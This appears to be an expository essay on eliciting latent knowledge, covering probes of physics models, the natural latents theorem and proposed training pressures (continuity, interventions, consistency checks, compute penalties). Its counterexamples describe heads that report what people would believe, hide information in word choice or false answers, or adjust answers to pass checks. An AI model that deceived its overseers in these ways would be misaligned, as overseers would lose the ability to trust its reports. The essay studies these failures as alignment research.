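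In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predicted forces in each of five samples. They got five different formulas, three of which didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in every sample. The fine-tuning labels were true-state labels, so correct labels and an excellent predictor weren't enough to make the model generalize according to Newton's law.

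Part of the failure may come from choosing force as the quantity to predict. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but when the sun is far heavier, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. It is therefore hard to infer from positions alone how the force differs from one planet to another, and the comparison model had an advantage because it received the masses. This doesn't explain errors within a single orbit, where the planet's mass stays the same.

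In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues also took a model that predicted moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. The boards it produced often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The model seemed to have kept only the distinctions it needed for its predictions. In the vault, a predictor could represent a real diamond and a perfect fake in the same way if the difference never affected a later frame.

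Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced some of the earlier model's trouble with orbits to its design. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated vector for every bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbors, and learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes on the network's internal activity.

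| What the probe estimates | Network sees up to 100 positions | Network sees 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Shape and orientation of the orbit | 0.998 | 0.9 |

The network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, but it computed something very close to Newton's force when it was given only two. The network with the long history made better forecasts, so a developer who cared only about forecasts would choose the network that represents force less clearly.

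This mismatch is mild, because physicists can name both sets of variables and convert between them. Liu and colleagues could look for the ellipse only because they already knew Kepler's laws, and they acknowledge that a probe requires knowing in advance what to look for. If the network had used a description that no physicist had thought of, nobody could have written the target for the probe.

### When a translation must exist

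Unfamiliar variables don't always prevent translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which one model's concept must be recoverable from another's. Suppose that a person and a predictor assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each also has hidden variables that explain everything the two sets have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once those variables are known. If Λ is the person's hidden variable, this means

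P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Now suppose that either set of observations alone is enough to determine the concept:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Then Λ must be a function of the predictor's hidden variables, whatever they are, because all the information shared by X₁ and X₂ passes through those variables, and Λ is part of that information. Temperature is a standard example. Two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which we can determine from either portion. Once we know it, the details of one portion give us no more information about the other.

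Without the second condition, the guarantee fails because the predictor could use X₁ itself as its hidden variable, and a concept that can't be read from X₁ might then not be recoverable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which each set of observations leaves only a little uncertainty about the concept.

The diamond's presence can meet the theorem's condition on an ordinary day, when a camera and a scale under the pedestal both detect it. A replica that both instruments register as the diamond violates the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the scenes that matter most. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. That translation could be very complicated, and training might not find it.

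Practical evidence suggests that concepts often converge anyway. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have candidate meanings. Researchers also find many recognizable concepts inside neural networks and can sometimes join parts of networks that were trained separately.

### The case for ordinary questions

Perhaps people don't need translations of unfamiliar physics. Christiano and colleagues aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, which means answering questions that already make sense to people and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood the situation. "Is the diamond in the room?" is such a question, even if the diamond was stolen using physics that nobody understands.

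Their examples show how much this restriction leaves out. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. If asked whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago, it should still answer "yes" if nothing happened to the chair. If someone replaced the chair with an identical one, by whatever method, the AI would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened. The AI doesn't have to explain fields or settle what makes a chair the same chair.

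They treat outdated concepts similarly. Suppose people blame flu on miasma, or bad air, while an AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill in the usual way after a party, "miasma" can refer to whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be that miasma wasn't the cause. If an AI puts a strawberry on a plate, people can judge whether it is a strawberry without deciding which arrangements of atoms count as one. They can ask whether it came from a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of an earlier one, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

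Simulators are well suited to teaching questions of this kind. An author can remove the diamond through a tunnel, a trapdoor or a bribed guard, or invent laws of physics, such as a blue light that lets stones pass through glass. In every scene, the record gives the location of the original diamond. A head trained on enough of these scenes could learn that "the diamond is on the pedestal" depends on where the diamond is, however it got there. When a real attack exploits an unknown property of transistors, the predictor may still predict that the diamond leaves the room. The head would then only have to read the diamond's location, so nobody would need to label the attack itself.

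This reply is strong because the most important answer no longer depends on the missing science. But it works only if the predictor represents the result of the unknown attack in roughly the same way as the results of the simulated ones. There is some reason to hope it would, since Mallen and colleagues' probes carried over from easy questions to hard ones, and the held-back-law experiment would test this directly. A self-reasoning head wouldn't benefit, because it would have to work out the attack's consequences itself.

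Christiano and colleagues also argue that answering ordinary questions may be enough for safety. If an AI keeps people alive, well and free to learn, those people can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. If the world is going well, it should be clear that people are healthy, so an ambiguous answer is a warning sign.

Christiano and colleagues give manipulation as their own counterexample. Someone watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen for its delayed effect, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nobody stole or injured anything, and each day looked normal, so answers to ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the problem. Christiano and colleagues hope to detect it by comparing many possible futures, since the person would have thought the paperclip plan a bad one after watching almost any other advertisement. They leave open whether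 an AI can answer questions about what might have happened. A simulator could label whether the person watched the advertisement, but there is again no rule for labeling whether the person was manipulated.

### Training pressures for heads that tie

A direct translator and a self-reasoning head can still score the same on the simulator's labels for ordinary questions. A trainer might add another reward or penalty to break the tie. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a 2022 contest for ideas of this kind and published counterexamples to the main ones. Most of the proposals aimed to rule out the human simulator, which true-state labels on misleading scenes already penalize. The counterexamples describe predictors that are possible but not necessarily likely. Running the held-back-law experiment with and without the added reward or penalty would show whether it helps in practice.

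Sam Marks proposed requiring continuity, meaning that the answers should change little when the predictor's state changes little. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing the diamond still in place in front of the camera, and does it faster in each attempt. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video looks normal. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalizing such jumps would therefore favor the translator. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Simulator access helps here because a trainer can measure how similar two scenes are from their records, without relying on the predictor's state. For real scenes, which have no such record, it might help to train the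 predictor to have smoother variables, like those in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*.

Another popular proposal rewards a head when its answers help a second model, for example to guess the predictor's internal activity. Honest answers should be useful because they convey what the predictor has worked out. But the head could hide information in its choice of words. Limiting it to "yes" and "no" blocks that channel, but the head could still encode information in false answers to questions that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. True-state labels greatly weaken this counterexample in simulated scenes, since training penalizes every false answer about a recorded fact. The head could still use the code on questions outside the record, so the trainer should reward usefulness only on questions that the generator can check.

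Abram Demski proposes using causal interventions. The trainer finds the smallest edit to the predictor's state that changes the head's answer from "present" to "absent", runs the rest of the predictor's computation and asks the head further questions. If the head reads the predictor's own representation of the diamond, the edit should affect later predicted events, so that a guard who reaches for the diamond grasps nothing. The counterexample is a head that checks an otherwise unimportant part of the state for instructions. The smallest edit then adds a coded instruction to pretend that the diamond is gone, and the head gives plausible answers consistent with its absence.

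A trainer can use a simulator to expose the note by removing the diamond from the simulated scene, running it again and comparing the result with the predictor's forecast from the edited state. Editing the note changes the head's answers but not the forecast of the guard's hand. This comparison needs an intervention with visible effects, so it would miss a perfect fake that nobody touches. It also doesn't help when the predictor spreads a fact over so much of its state that finding the right edit is impractical.

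A trainer could also build up to a powerful predictor gradually. The first head reads a weak predictor, for which direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. Each later head reads a slightly stronger predictor and is penalized for differing from the previous head. This works if predictors change gradually, but a stronger one may introduce a new way of forecasting, as when a model of the Game of Life switches from tracking individual cells to tracking moving objects. The head then needs a new translation, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. Liu and colleagues' orbit networks show that such different ways of forecasting occur. New true-state labels at every stage would penalize the human simulator whenever the predictor uses the new method on simulated scenes, but they would not help if it uses the method only for events absent from the simulation.

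Pairs of counterfactual scenes that look the same but differ in the record already penalize a head that ignores the difference or guesses at random. Christiano and colleagues suggest also looking for odd patterns across many scenes, which requires no labels. For example, some innocent-looking commands might lead to hidden tampering 49% of the time and to a successful defense of the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half the scenes. People don't know what the commands do and consider both explanations equally likely, so the human simulator gives each a probability of 50% whenever the diamond looks safe.

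Over all the scenes, the human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defense 25% of the time. If the two reports were independent, it would give both in about 6% of scenes, but it does so in only 0.5%. The direct translator also reports both in 0.5% of scenes, but its individual rates are 49% and 1%, so chance would produce that overlap. The strange negative correlation thus distinguishes the human simulator from the direct translator. A more sophisticated head could learn which patterns people check and adjust its answers to look consistent. Comparing its answers with the true frequencies would reveal the adjustment in simulated scenes, but it could still go undetected in unlabelled real scenes.

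A penalty on computing time targets the self-reasoning head more directly, because that head has to repeat work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that this work may be easy in the training scenes, and that translating from a very large predictor may take longer than repeating it. They left open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a big enough advantage. A simulator is well suited to building such a dataset because it can produce long chains of hidden events with known outcomes. For example, a ball could enter a covered maze and bounce twenty times before it stops. The translator could look up these outcomes only if the predictor had forecast them correctly.

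Since no single pressure is reliable, Christiano and colleagues would train many heads in different ways and treat a plan as suspicious if any of them reports tampering. They expect most bad heads to fail by missing tampering that people would miss too, so even one alarm deserves attention. However, using many heads also produces more false alarms. If each of twenty heads wrongly reports a swap in 2% of ordinary scenes, and their mistakes are independent, at least one head would raise an alarm in about a third of those scenes.
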